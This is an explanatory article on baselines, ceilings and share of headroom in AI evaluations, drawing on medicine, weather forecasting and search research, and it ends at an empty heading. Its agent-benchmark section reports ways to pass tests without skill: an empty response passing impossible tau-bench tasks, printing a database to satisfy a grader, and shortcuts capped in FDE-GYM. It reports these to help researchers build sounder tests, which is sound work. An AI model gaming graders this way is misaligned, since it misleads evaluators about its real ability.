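# Choosing baselines and ceilings when judging gains on AI evaluations

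## What a gain on an evaluation is measured against

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers use the scores as an indicator of progress on some wider ability. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on machine learning, separates the concrete problem from the ability it stands for. For example, ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs with an accuracy measure, which people use in the hope of learning about image classification more broadly.

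Scoring requires an answer key, the reference answers or tests used to decide whether a response counts as correct. The key for a multiple-choice exam is a list of letters, and for a programming benchmark it is usually a set of automatic tests that the code must pass. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of responses counted as correct.

Announcements of new AI models and methods normally give a score and a gain, such as 80%, up from 50%. The baseline is the result with which the new score is compared, in this case 50%. The ceiling, which usually goes unmentioned, is the expected score of a system that answers every answerable question correctly and has not seen the answer key. A question is answerable if the information given is enough to determine the intended answer and the key accepts every correct answer. Many benchmarks contain questions that don't meet these conditions,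 because the key is wrong or the question leaves out something essential, so the ceiling can be well below 100%. The definition excludes systems that have seen the key because of contamination, the exposure of a model during training to the test questions or their answers. A contaminated model can reproduce the key's wrong answers from memory and score above the ceiling.

A score means little without these two reference points. A score of 80% is poor on a test where giving the same answer every time yields 82%, but close to perfect on a test where a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong. The score also depends on the evaluation setup: the prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) the model may produce, the tools it may use, and the code that reads its answers. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) measured the effect of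 prompt wording by running seven small open models on eight tasks, first with the original prompts and then with many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings. The largest gaps reached 15 percentage points, in both directions. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, though GPT-4.1 showed the same bias. Jo and Wilson conclude that a benchmark score is an inference about ability and rests on assumptions that people seldom state when they report it.

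### Share of headroom

The distance between the baseline and the ceiling is the headroom. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives the share of headroom, the fraction of the possible improvement that the new system achieved. With *s* for the new score, *b* for the baseline and *c* for the ceiling:

share of headroom = (*s* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

With a baseline of 50 and a ceiling of 100, the announced score of 80 is a gain of 30 points, or 60% of the possible gain (30/50). If the older system scores 70 when retested with a decent prompt, and an audit of the questions puts the ceiling at 84, the gain falls to 10 points but its share of the possible gain rises to 71% (10/14). The table also gives the results of making only one of the two corrections.

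| Correction made | Baseline | Ceiling | Gain in points | Headroom | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Baseline only | 70 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Ceiling only | 50 | 84 | 30 | 34 | 88% |
| Both | 70 | 84 | 10 | 14 | 71% |

A sceptic who re-measures the baseline but leaves the ceiling at 100 would report that the new system closed a third of the gap. A supporter who corrects the ceiling by auditing the questions, but keeps the old baseline, would report nearly nine tenths. Both figures are far off, even though the work behind them is honest, because each person corrected only one of the two reference points.

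Rewriting the share as 1 − (*c* − *s*)/(*c* − *b*) shows why, since *c* − *s* is the new system's avoidable errors and *c* − *b* is the baseline's. A stronger baseline has fewer avoidable errors, so the new system's remaining errors are a larger fraction of them and the share falls. A lower ceiling reclassifies equally many errors as unavoidable for both systems, which shrinks the fraction and raises the share. The net effect of the two corrections depends on the numbers. If the audit had put the ceiling at 95 instead of 84, the corrected share would have been 40%, below the original 60%.

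A share of zero means the new system only matches the baseline, and a negative share means it does worse. A share above one means the ceiling estimate is too low, the system got lucky on broken questions, or it has seen the answer key. When the headroom is narrow, small errors in *b* or *c* change the share a lot, so it needs an uncertainty range. Some AI safety researchers call this ratio "performance gap recovered".

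### The same ratio in medicine and weather forecasting

Other fields met this problem long before machine learning did. In medicine it arises when two clinicians classify the same patients and someone wants to know how well they agree. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent of each other. All of that agreement is what chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

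κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This is the share of headroom with chance as the baseline and complete agreement as the ceiling.

The formula does not define "chance". *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 (85%). If chance means that each tosses a fair coin, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each tosses a coin weighted by how often that obstetrician says "abnormal", kappa is 0.69, and with a single weighted coin for both it is 0.68. The choice makes little difference in this case, but it makes a large one when one category is rare. Suppose that two observers each call 5% of cases abnormal and agree on 92% of all cases. They achieve 84% of the possible improvement over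 fair coins, but only about 16% of the possible improvement over weighted coins, which would already agree 90.5% of the time.

Meteorologists call the same ratio a "skill score". It is the forecast's score minus a reference forecast's score, divided by the perfect score minus the reference's score. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group connected with the World Meteorological Organization, treats one of these measures, the Heidke skill score, as identical to Cohen's kappa. Its guidance adds that random chance is usually not the best reference. A forecaster should also have to beat the long-term average for the season, or a forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

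The standard cautionary case dates from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts. According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history page of the US National Weather Service, Finley claimed accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, gives the full counts, which show that Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6%. He achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a random forecaster who predicts tornadoes as often as he did. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51 errors, and Finley made 44 more than that, so his share of the possible improvement over that baseline was −86%.

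Finley's forecasts contained real information, as the positive share shows. They caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have caught none. The negative share shows that plain accuracy is a bad measure when the event is rare. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would get the wrong idea.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that the perfect score used in the skill score ratio is often unattainable, because nobody can observe the present state of the atmosphere exactly. A forecast that used all the available information would still have a skill score below one, so readers would think it could be improved. The denominator should use the best score attainable given the observations, but Wheatcroft holds that in practice nobody knows that score, and would rather report the plain difference between two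 forecasts. AI benchmarks have the same problem, though their ceilings are somewhat easier to estimate because people can inspect the questions one by one and estimate how many have no determinable answer. For AI evaluations, it is sensible to report the gain both in points and as a share of the gap between the baseline and ceiling, and to give those two scores so that readers can recompute both figures.

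Some language-model leaderboards use the ratio. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, subtracts the random-guessing score from the raw score, then divides by the difference between the maximum score and the guessing score. The guessing score is 1/*n* for multiple-choice questions with *n* options and zero for questions with free-text answers. A raw score of 70% on a four-option test thus becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. This removes the credit for guessing, but the ceiling is still the maximum score, so a model that makes no mistakes would score below 100% on any test with errors in its answer key.

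### What a baseline can establish

Guessing is a suitable baseline for some claims but useless for others. People use comparisons to answer three different questions, and each needs its own baseline.

Comparing a model's score with a zero-skill baseline shows whether the model has any skill at all. This baseline is the score one can reach without the ability under test, for example by guessing, always giving the same answer or doing nothing. In a related method, the partial-input baseline, the experimenter withholds the part of the question needed to answer it, such as the passage in a reading-comprehension test, and records how well a model does anyway. A high score means that the remaining text gives the answers away.

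To show that a new method's added complexity is justified, researchers have to compare it with a strong simple baseline, meaning a simple method tuned as carefully as the new one. Beating random guessing is not enough, because a simpler method might have done as well. Liao and colleagues list many cases where researchers left this comparison out. In information retrieval, for instance, a 2004 method that used no neural network outperformed every neural approach developed up to 2019.

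To find out whether a change to a model caused a gain, researchers need the score of the starting model, meaning the model before the change. The change might be further training, or agent software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. Both versions need the same evaluation setup and the same elicitation, which is the effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can. Otherwise the gain mixes the effect of the change with the effect of better prompts or longer answers. Liao and colleagues describe this problem in deep metric learning, where researchers train networks to place similar items close together. When later studies gave old and new methods the same underlying network and tuning budget, the differences between the best methods were marginal at best. Most of the apparent progress had come from newer networks and more tuning. When the question is whether an AI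 system helps people do something, the baseline is a group working without the system, and the uplift is the difference between their results and those of a group using it.

One result can look very different under the three comparisons. Suppose a model with new agent software scores 80 on a four-option test, where guessing yields 25. The same model with one careful prompt and a majority vote over several attempts scores 74. With the developer's previous agent software and the same token limit, it scores 77. The gain is 55 points over guessing, 6 over the prompt with voting, and 3 over the previous software. All three figures are correct, but the 55-point gain is the wrong one to use when arguing that the new software is worth its cost.

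### Who gains from a weak baseline

Researchers usually choose the baseline that their own method has to beat. Tuning that baseline takes time and computing power, and if the tuning works, it reduces the gain they can report.

The most detailed audit of weak baselines concerns machine learning applied to physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, collected papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of standard numerical methods. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat the standard methods had used a weak baseline. Many had timed a rough machine-learned solution against a highly accurate conventional one, although the conventional solver would also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others had compared against an inefficient solver. When McGreivy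 and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, the conventional method was faster in seven, including one where a paper had reported a 24-fold speed-up but the machine-learning method turned out to be ten times slower.

They attribute the pattern to good intentions and bad incentives. Researchers in the field want to find uses for machine learning and are less interested in where it fails. Reviewers favour novel ideas and positive results, so a paper with a weak baseline is, other things equal, more likely to be accepted at a prestigious venue and widely cited. Academic promotion and well-paid industry jobs depend on the presumption that the methods work. Nobody has measured these motives directly, but two findings are consistent with the explanation. Nine of the ten most cited papers in the audit had weak baselines. And among 60 papers on a technique known to be slower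 than conventional solvers, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the papers that claimed a win.

Conditions in mainstream AI research are similar. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to the state of the art, notes that authors who hedge their conclusions compete at a disadvantage and that almost nobody enforces standards of comparison. In the interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers in language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models, while those in human-computer interaction felt no such pressure. The sample is small, and demanding a comparison discourages weak baselines only if reviewers also ask how well the authors ran the competing method. Companies also have a commercial stake in the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism from several disciplines, cites the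 charge that companies use benchmark results as marketing.

Researchers can report weak baselines without acting in bad faith, and part of the problem may be easy to fix. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared the baseline figures in papers on graph learning, which deals with networks of linked items, with the best results already published for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly better published result at the time. This measure counts a paper even if only one of its baselines is weak, so papers with more baselines are more likely to be counted. Among individual results, the rate peaked at 29.6% on the worst dataset. The rates were lower for a family of benchmarks whose maintainers keep a leaderboard by hand, where authors can quickly look up the best known result.

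## Finding the score that needs no skill

A zero-skill baseline can vary widely depending on whether the system guesses, repeats one answer, does nothing or exploits clues in the wording, so it makes sense to try each strategy that applies and keep the highest score. The scores for guessing and repeating one answer can be calculated with arithmetic alone. Scoring an agent that does nothing takes one run of the benchmark, and measuring how much the clues help takes a run in which a capable model gets incomplete questions.

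### Guessing and constant answers

A uniform guesser scores 1/*m* on questions with *m* options, so if the number of options varies, the guessing score is the average of 1/*m* over the questions. A test with equal numbers of two-option and five-option questions has a guessing score of 35%.

The expected score from uniform random guessing does not depend on how often each option is correct. Yauney and Mimno (2024) give a short proof in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*: on a question with *m* options, a uniform guesser picks the right answer with probability 1/*m*, whichever option it is. If "A" is correct nine times out of ten, always answering "A" scores 90%, while picking letters at random still scores 1/*m* on average. The best constant answer scores the share of questions with the most common label, which is at least 1/*m* when all questions have the same *m* options.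 Its advantage over random guessing is small on a multiple-choice exam with shuffled options but can be very large on yes/no tests with a rare event, as it was with Finley's tornado forecasts.

One might suspect that some cleverer mixture of answers would do better still. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *The dutch draw*, settle this for tasks with two classes, positive and negative. They consider every strategy that labels a random fraction θ of the items positive without looking at them. If a fraction π of the items really are positive, the expected accuracy is

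θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)

This is a straight line in θ, so its highest point is at one end, where the strategy labels everything positive or everything negative. In the same analysis of many other common measures, the best strategy was usually also to give the same answer always or almost always.

The measure determines which constant answer scores best and how high it scores. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the system flags). If π is the share of all items that are positive, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). When two thirds of the items are positive, the F1 is 0.8, which many readers would take for a good result.

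*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to find flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, and reports its results alongside the scores from giving the same answer every time. At detecting whether a question already appears online, the tool's best combination of model and search engine had an F1 of 0.68, while declaring every question contaminated would have given 0.70. However, its accuracy was 71%, against 54% for that constant answer, and its kappa was 0.44 against zero. At detecting writing errors in exams for students, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Answering "no error" every time would have agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The tool clearly detects something in both cases, but a reader who saw only the F1 in the first or only the accuracy in the second would have no reason to think so.

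### The best of many guesses

Researchers often try several prompts and report the best score. Each score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest selects for luck as well as prompt quality. Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. They call the expected score of the best guesser the maximum random baseline.

It follows from the binomial distribution in a few steps. Suppose a test has *n* questions and a guesser gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is

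P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability of *k* or fewer correct answers, which is the sum of these terms from 0 to *k*. The best of *t* independent guessers has *k* or fewer correct only if all *t* of them do, and the probability of that is *F*(*k*)ᵗ. To get the probability that the best guesser has exactly *k* correct, subtract the probability of *k* − 1 or fewer:

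P(best = *k*) = *F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ

The expected accuracy of the best guesser is then

(1/*n*) · Σ *k* · [*F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ], summed over *k* from 0 to *n*

With one attempt this reduces to *p*, the ordinary guessing score.

When the best of ten prompts is chosen on a test of 100 two-option questions, Yauney and Mimno put the guessing baseline at 57.5% instead of 50% (summing the formula exactly gives 57.7%). A single guesser gets 58 or more right about 7% of the time, but at least one of ten guessers does so about half the time. The effect shrinks quickly with more questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise the baseline to the same level.

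The bar is an average, so the best of *t* guessers beats it about half the time, and a score slightly above it is weak evidence of skill. A better figure for ruling out luck is the probability that the best of *t* guessers gets at least *x* answers right, which is 1 − *F*(*x* − 1)ᵗ. For 65 correct out of 100, it is about 0.2% with one prompt and 1.7% with the best of ten. Both the bar and this probability assume independent attempts. Different prompts for the same model tend to produce overlapping answers, so luck raises the best score less, and the bar is probably a little too high for real prompts. The bar can be too low on a test with an unbalanced key, since always answering "yes" scores 60% if 60 of the 100 answers are "yes".

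To see how much it matters to use the maximum random baseline instead of ordinary chance, Yauney and Mimno tested six open models on 16 tasks from the BIG-bench Lite collection. They put one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 288 experiments, and usually kept the best of 200 sets of examples in each. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline.

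Yauney and Mimno found that rate in a setting they chose to be difficult. The models had about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, and no task had more than 200 questions. Four tasks, including identifying languages and guessing films from emoji, account for 44 of the 56 reversals, and eight tasks had none. When they applied the same bar to published results from two other groups, only 3% to 10% of the results that had beaten ordinary chance failed it. The correction matters most for weak models on small, hard tests and makes little difference to a model that scores 90%.

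Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on a second set that they use only once. Ordinary chance is then the right baseline for the second set. The stronger baseline still helps them decide whether a prompt is worth testing on the second set. In Yauney and Mimno's experiments, prompts that beat the stronger baseline on the first set were more likely to beat chance on the second than prompts that had beaten only ordinary chance.

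Readers can compute the no-skill score if they know the number of questions and the number of prompts, but papers usually leave out the number of prompts. In a random sample of 20 papers on prompting with examples from a 2023 conference, three stated that their score was the best over several prompts, and only one of those three stated how often the authors had used the questions.

### Doing nothing

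An agent benchmark gives a model tools and a task to complete, such as changing a booking or repairing a program. There is usually no list of options to guess from, so the simplest strategy that needs no skill is to take no action, which one would expect to score zero.

An agent that returns an empty response scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In τ-bench, the agent works as a customer service representative who talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and has to follow the company's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the request is deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, and the benchmark checks this by comparing the database at the end with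 the database at the start. An empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so the agent passes without looking up the ticket or reading the rules.

An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, so the empty response beat it. But the empty response scores zero on the 62% of tasks that require action, whereas the GPT-4o agent presumably completed some of those and wrongly acted on some impossible requests. A single percentage mixes the ability to carry out a request with the ability to recognise one that should be refused. Reporting possible and impossible requests separately would show each ability, though the second score would still need evidence that the agent had consulted the rules.

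Other strategies that need no skill can add to the idle score. In a further 2% of airline tasks, the grading only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Together with the impossible requests, this raises the score available without skill to 40%. Zhu and colleagues found a related weakness in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Its language model grader accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". They turned these cases into a checklist for developers of agent benchmarks, which includes checks against guessing, listing every possible answer and making trivial changes.

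A later cleaned version of the airline test, described in Princeton's *Benchmark* listing, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks, leaving out those with faulty answer keys or unclear instructions. Dropping tasks changes the proportion of impossible requests, so the idle agent's score of 38% does not apply to the smaller set, and anyone who uses that set needs to run the idle agent on it again.

A benchmark can also set the zero of its scale at the score of an agent that does nothing. *FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 95 tasks in which an agent has to improve a working system in a simulated company, such as one that pays insurance or delivery claims. The result is measured on the customer's own business metric and expressed as a share of headroom, with doing nothing as the baseline and a solution written by experts as the upper reference. The developers admitted a task only if leaving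 the system alone scored 0 and the reference solution scored at least 0.95. They also tried more than 270 shortcuts and ways around the rules, and capped a shortcut's score at 0.8.

An agent can score below zero on this scale, because a system that pays out invalid claims is worse than the one it replaced. The best of the 13 model configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56 and fell below zero on five of the 95 tasks. The four weakest fell below zero on 60% to 83% of tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing so on 79.

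Part of this comes from the scoring rules. The final score deducts a penalty for each message to the customer's staff, and nobody told the agents about it. Before the penalty, the systems built by GPT-6 Luna were on average exactly as good as the unchanged ones, so its negative average came from the messages alone. Other weak models left systems worse than the unchanged ones even without the penalty, Mistral Small 4 on 51 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking on 55. The three leading models did so on one to four tasks each. A customer would usually have been better off with no agent than with a weak one, which a scale that stops at zero could not have shown.

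### Withholding part of the question

The remaining check is the partial-input baseline, which reveals clues in the question itself.

The method became well known through work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, researchers tested models that saw only the hypothesis. Judging how the two sentences relate requires seeing both, so a higher score than a model would get by always giving the same answer pointed to artifacts, patterns in the dataset that give the label away.

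For multiple-choice tests, the usual version removes the question and leaves the options. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks this way and took the majority result. The models also had to guess the missing question, and another language model judged whether the guess matched the original. The table gives results for eight of the benchmarks.

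| Benchmark | Subject | Solved from the options alone | Solved without correctly guessing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of a text | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | School science | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 49% | 9% |
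| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 27% | 10% |
| QASC | School science | 13% | 4% |

These rates should be compared with the score a single random guesser would get. PIQA has two options per question, so guessing would score 50%, compared with its rate of 88%. QASC has eight options, so its 13% is about the guessing score. MMLU has four, so its 49% is nearly twice the guessing score.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) dispute that much of what these benchmarks measure is skill at exploiting badly written options. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks with and without the questions, then read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of the models wrote while answering ARC items from the options alone. Some models did use shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled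 facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or worked out what the question must have been, as students with partial knowledge do in exams. When the models tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, the reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when they answered wrongly.

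On this view, a model that infers the question from the four options and then answers it has used much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the larger audit. Excluding the correctly inferred questions lowers the TruthfulQA figure from 83% to 6%. The remaining successes still overstate the role of shortcuts, because they include lucky guesses.

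The weak point of this defence is memorisation. A model that saw the test during training could recover the question from its options, and the audit would count that as legitimate inference. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions and 45% of the MMLU questions online. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study of the same behaviour, favours more complex strategies as the explanation but concedes that memorisation cannot be ruled out entirely. The 2025 experiments have the same limitation, although none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word. HellaSwag is some evidence against memorisation as a general explanation, since models solved 84% of it from the options and the audit found almost none of it online. The reasoning texts also may not reflect how the models reached their answers. They passed three standard checks, including whether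 they mentioned cues that the experimenters had planted, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat the texts only as soft evidence.

A high score without the question shows that a shortcut or an inference was available, but not that the model relied on it in the normal test, since it may work differently when it can see the question. On SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning scored nearly the same with and without the question, which is a reason to distrust their normal scores. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. In the audit, shortcuts in the narrower sense, where a model finds the answer without correctly guessing the question, do not seem to have raised the overall scores. Given the complete questions, ten models averaged 77% on those that had been solved this way, the same as on all the others. The result looks like inflation only when all the questions solvable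 from the options alone are grouped together, because the models averaged 85% on those and 69% on the rest.

Authors can also use the reasoning texts to repair individual questions. The options in one ARC question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the answer from the options. This is one case, not a tested procedure, but it is more useful to an author than a percentage for the whole benchmark.

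The options-only score can also replace random guessing as the baseline when calculating the share of headroom. The ten models in the audit averaged 79% on MMLU. With the ceiling provisionally set at 100%, that is 72% of the headroom above random guessing, but about 59% of the headroom above the options-only score. The options-only score is the right baseline for a claim that the models understood and used the questions, but it is too strict for a claim that they know the subjects, because it gives no credit for knowledge that helped them infer the question from the options.

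## Building a strong simple competitor

Once a system has beaten the zero-skill baseline, the next step is to compare it with a strong simple baseline. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, trace this advice to a 1995 book on empirical methods for AI, in which Cohen told researchers always to test sophisticated methods against seemingly stupider ones. The same reasoning applies to comparing a language model with its earlier version, or an interpretability tool with a simple classifier, but most of the evidence comes from fields that use machine learning for prediction.

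In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, Lafrance (2026) is unusually frank about having first used a weak baseline. The study tests a pipeline built around a tabular foundation model, a neural network that classifies a new row of data by comparing it with labelled rows in its input. One dataset consists of recordings of ten kinds of city sound, each described by 40 numbers that summarise its spectrum. In an early version of the study, the pipeline scored 97% on this dataset and an untuned linear classifier scored 55%. Lafrance later added gradient-boosted trees, a method that sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. After 50 tuning trials, the trees scored about 90%, which reduced the pipeline's gain from 42 points to about 7. The table adds a second dataset, with 50 kinds of sound, and the share of headroom, with the ceiling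 provisionally set at 100%.

| Dataset | Untuned linear classifier | Tuned trees | Pipeline | Gain over linear | Gain over trees | Share of headroom, linear | Share of headroom, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sounds | 55% | 90% | 97% | 42 points | 7 points | 93% | 70% |
| 50 kinds of sound | 23% | 45% | 64% | 41 points | 19 points | 53% | 35% |

(Lafrance puts the original gain on city sounds at about 46 points, slightly more than the difference between these scores.)

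A third dataset represents the 50 kinds of sound with different numerical features. On it, the strongest simple competitor was a tuned version of the linear classifier. Tuning reduced the gain from about 36 points to 18, so half of the original gain came from using an untuned baseline.

The pipeline still removes most of the trees' errors on city sounds, a real gain, though much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Across all 35 datasets in the main panel, Lafrance found a clear gain on five, averaging 12.6 points, and little difference on the other 30. For those 30, the argument for the pipeline is that it is quick to set up and needs no tuning for each dataset.

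### How to build one

The competitor should come from the simplest class of model that could plausibly do the task, such as gradient-boosted trees for data in tables, a linear model for forecasts or keyword matching for search. The best simple method is hard to predict, so it makes sense to try several and keep the strongest. On two of Lafrance's datasets, another tree-based method with default settings beat the carefully tuned trees.

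The simple competitor should get the same training data and input features as the new method. If the new method works from richer features, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from the method or from the features. Lafrance holds the features fixed for this reason, and separately reports how the pipeline compares with specialised models whose developers retrain the whole network for each task. Those models usually score higher but take 4 to 200 times as long to adapt. Identical features suit a claim about one component, but if the claim is that a whole system is the best available, the competitor should be free to use whatever features suit it.

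An equal tuning budget is hard to define. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, gave each tunable method about 20 trials, where a trial tests one combination of settings. That covered every option for the best simple methods, which had a single setting with 19 possible values, but only a few of the possible combinations for the neural networks, which had several settings each. Equal trials can therefore favour the simple method, and equal computing time would favour it even more, since one of the networks took 104 seconds to fit and the simple method took 0.1. An earlier study by Kindji and colleagues, which Shrivastava cites, found that the newest neural methods won when tuning was unlimited but lost their advantage under a fixed computing budget. No definition is fair in every case, so researchers should state the budget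 they used and, if they have the compute, check whether a larger one changes the ranking.

As with the choice of prompts, all of this tuning should use separate validation data and leave the test data for the final measurement. Lafrance's pipeline, which has four variants, matched or beat the strongest simple method on 33 of the 35 datasets when the variant was chosen by its test score. It did so on 27 when the variant was chosen by its validation score, which is the only option open to a real user. The baseline's settings should also be chosen on validation data, since picking them by test score inflates its results in the same way.

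Training also involves chance, for example in a network's starting values, so researchers should run each tuned method several times with different random seeds. Shrivastava ran every method five times, and in 43 of 53 comparisons the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between runs. With only one run per method, a different method could easily have ranked first.

### The dispute over neural search

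In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (December 2018), Lin repeated the comparisons from two recent papers on neural search engines, but with better keyword search as the baseline. Both papers, which Lin did not name, had reported results on Robust04, a collection of news articles with about 250 queries and human judgements of which articles are relevant.

Lin's competitor combined two old techniques. BM25 is a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words and a correction for the document's length. RM3 takes the top results of a first search, adds words that are common in them to the query, and searches again. Lin tried every combination of settings on a grid, 760 for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3, and used the same data splits as the original papers.

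The measure is average precision, which reaches 1 when every relevant document ranks above every irrelevant one. In the first paper, the best neural model scored 0.297 and the paper's own keyword baseline scored 0.287. Lin's tuned baseline matched the neural model at 0.297. In the second paper, the best neural model scored 0.272 and the better of two baselines scored 0.250, while Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.296.

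The two baselines were weak for different reasons. The first paper's baseline was well tuned, as Lin confirmed by getting nearly the same score from the same formula, but it combined query expansion with a slightly worse ranking formula than BM25. The second paper's baseline was an off-the-shelf BM25 without query expansion, and it scored 0.238, against 0.253 for Lin's BM25. Lin concedes that Robust04 was a side experiment in that paper, whose main aim was to improve on earlier neural models. He suspects that neglected tuning is the biggest cause of weak baselines in general.

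Two hand-picked papers are weak evidence about a whole field, so for *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable scores on Robust04. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline was below the median entry in the 2004 competition that produced the collection. In 65 (60%), even the best result was below that of RM3 with default settings. The highest score in all 109 papers dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other matters, not high scores, so the 60% somewhat overstates the problem.

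That study, which Lin co-authored, also tested whether neural models could improve on his baseline by reordering its results. Only one of the five models, DRMM, made a statistically significant difference, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain was only about half as large with the stronger baseline. This can happen when a new method and a better baseline pick up the same signals. The experiment used one software package's versions of the five models, which may not have been the best. However, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, reports that another team tested more neural methods with entirely different code and again found that most could not beat well-tuned keyword search.

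By then the situation had changed because of BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and released in October 2018. The survey describes its effect on MS MARCO, a test in which systems rank passages from web pages for real Bing queries. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. At the start of January 2019, BM25 scored 0.167 and the best system scored 0.278. Less than a week later, a system based on BERT scored 0.365.

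In *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019) then tried BERT on news articles, where the earlier neural models had failed. They scored each sentence separately and combined the results, which gave the highest average precision of any neural method that they knew of. Lin publicly took back his scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, in the December 2019 issue of the journal that had carried the original critique.

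Lin recanted his doubts about the promise of neural search, but the repeated comparisons from 2018 still stand. He had limited his criticism to collections without large amounts of data on users' behaviour, and pretraining turned out to make up for much of that missing data. BERT also beat the best existing system by almost 9 points, so there was little to dispute about the baseline.

### Where simple methods have won

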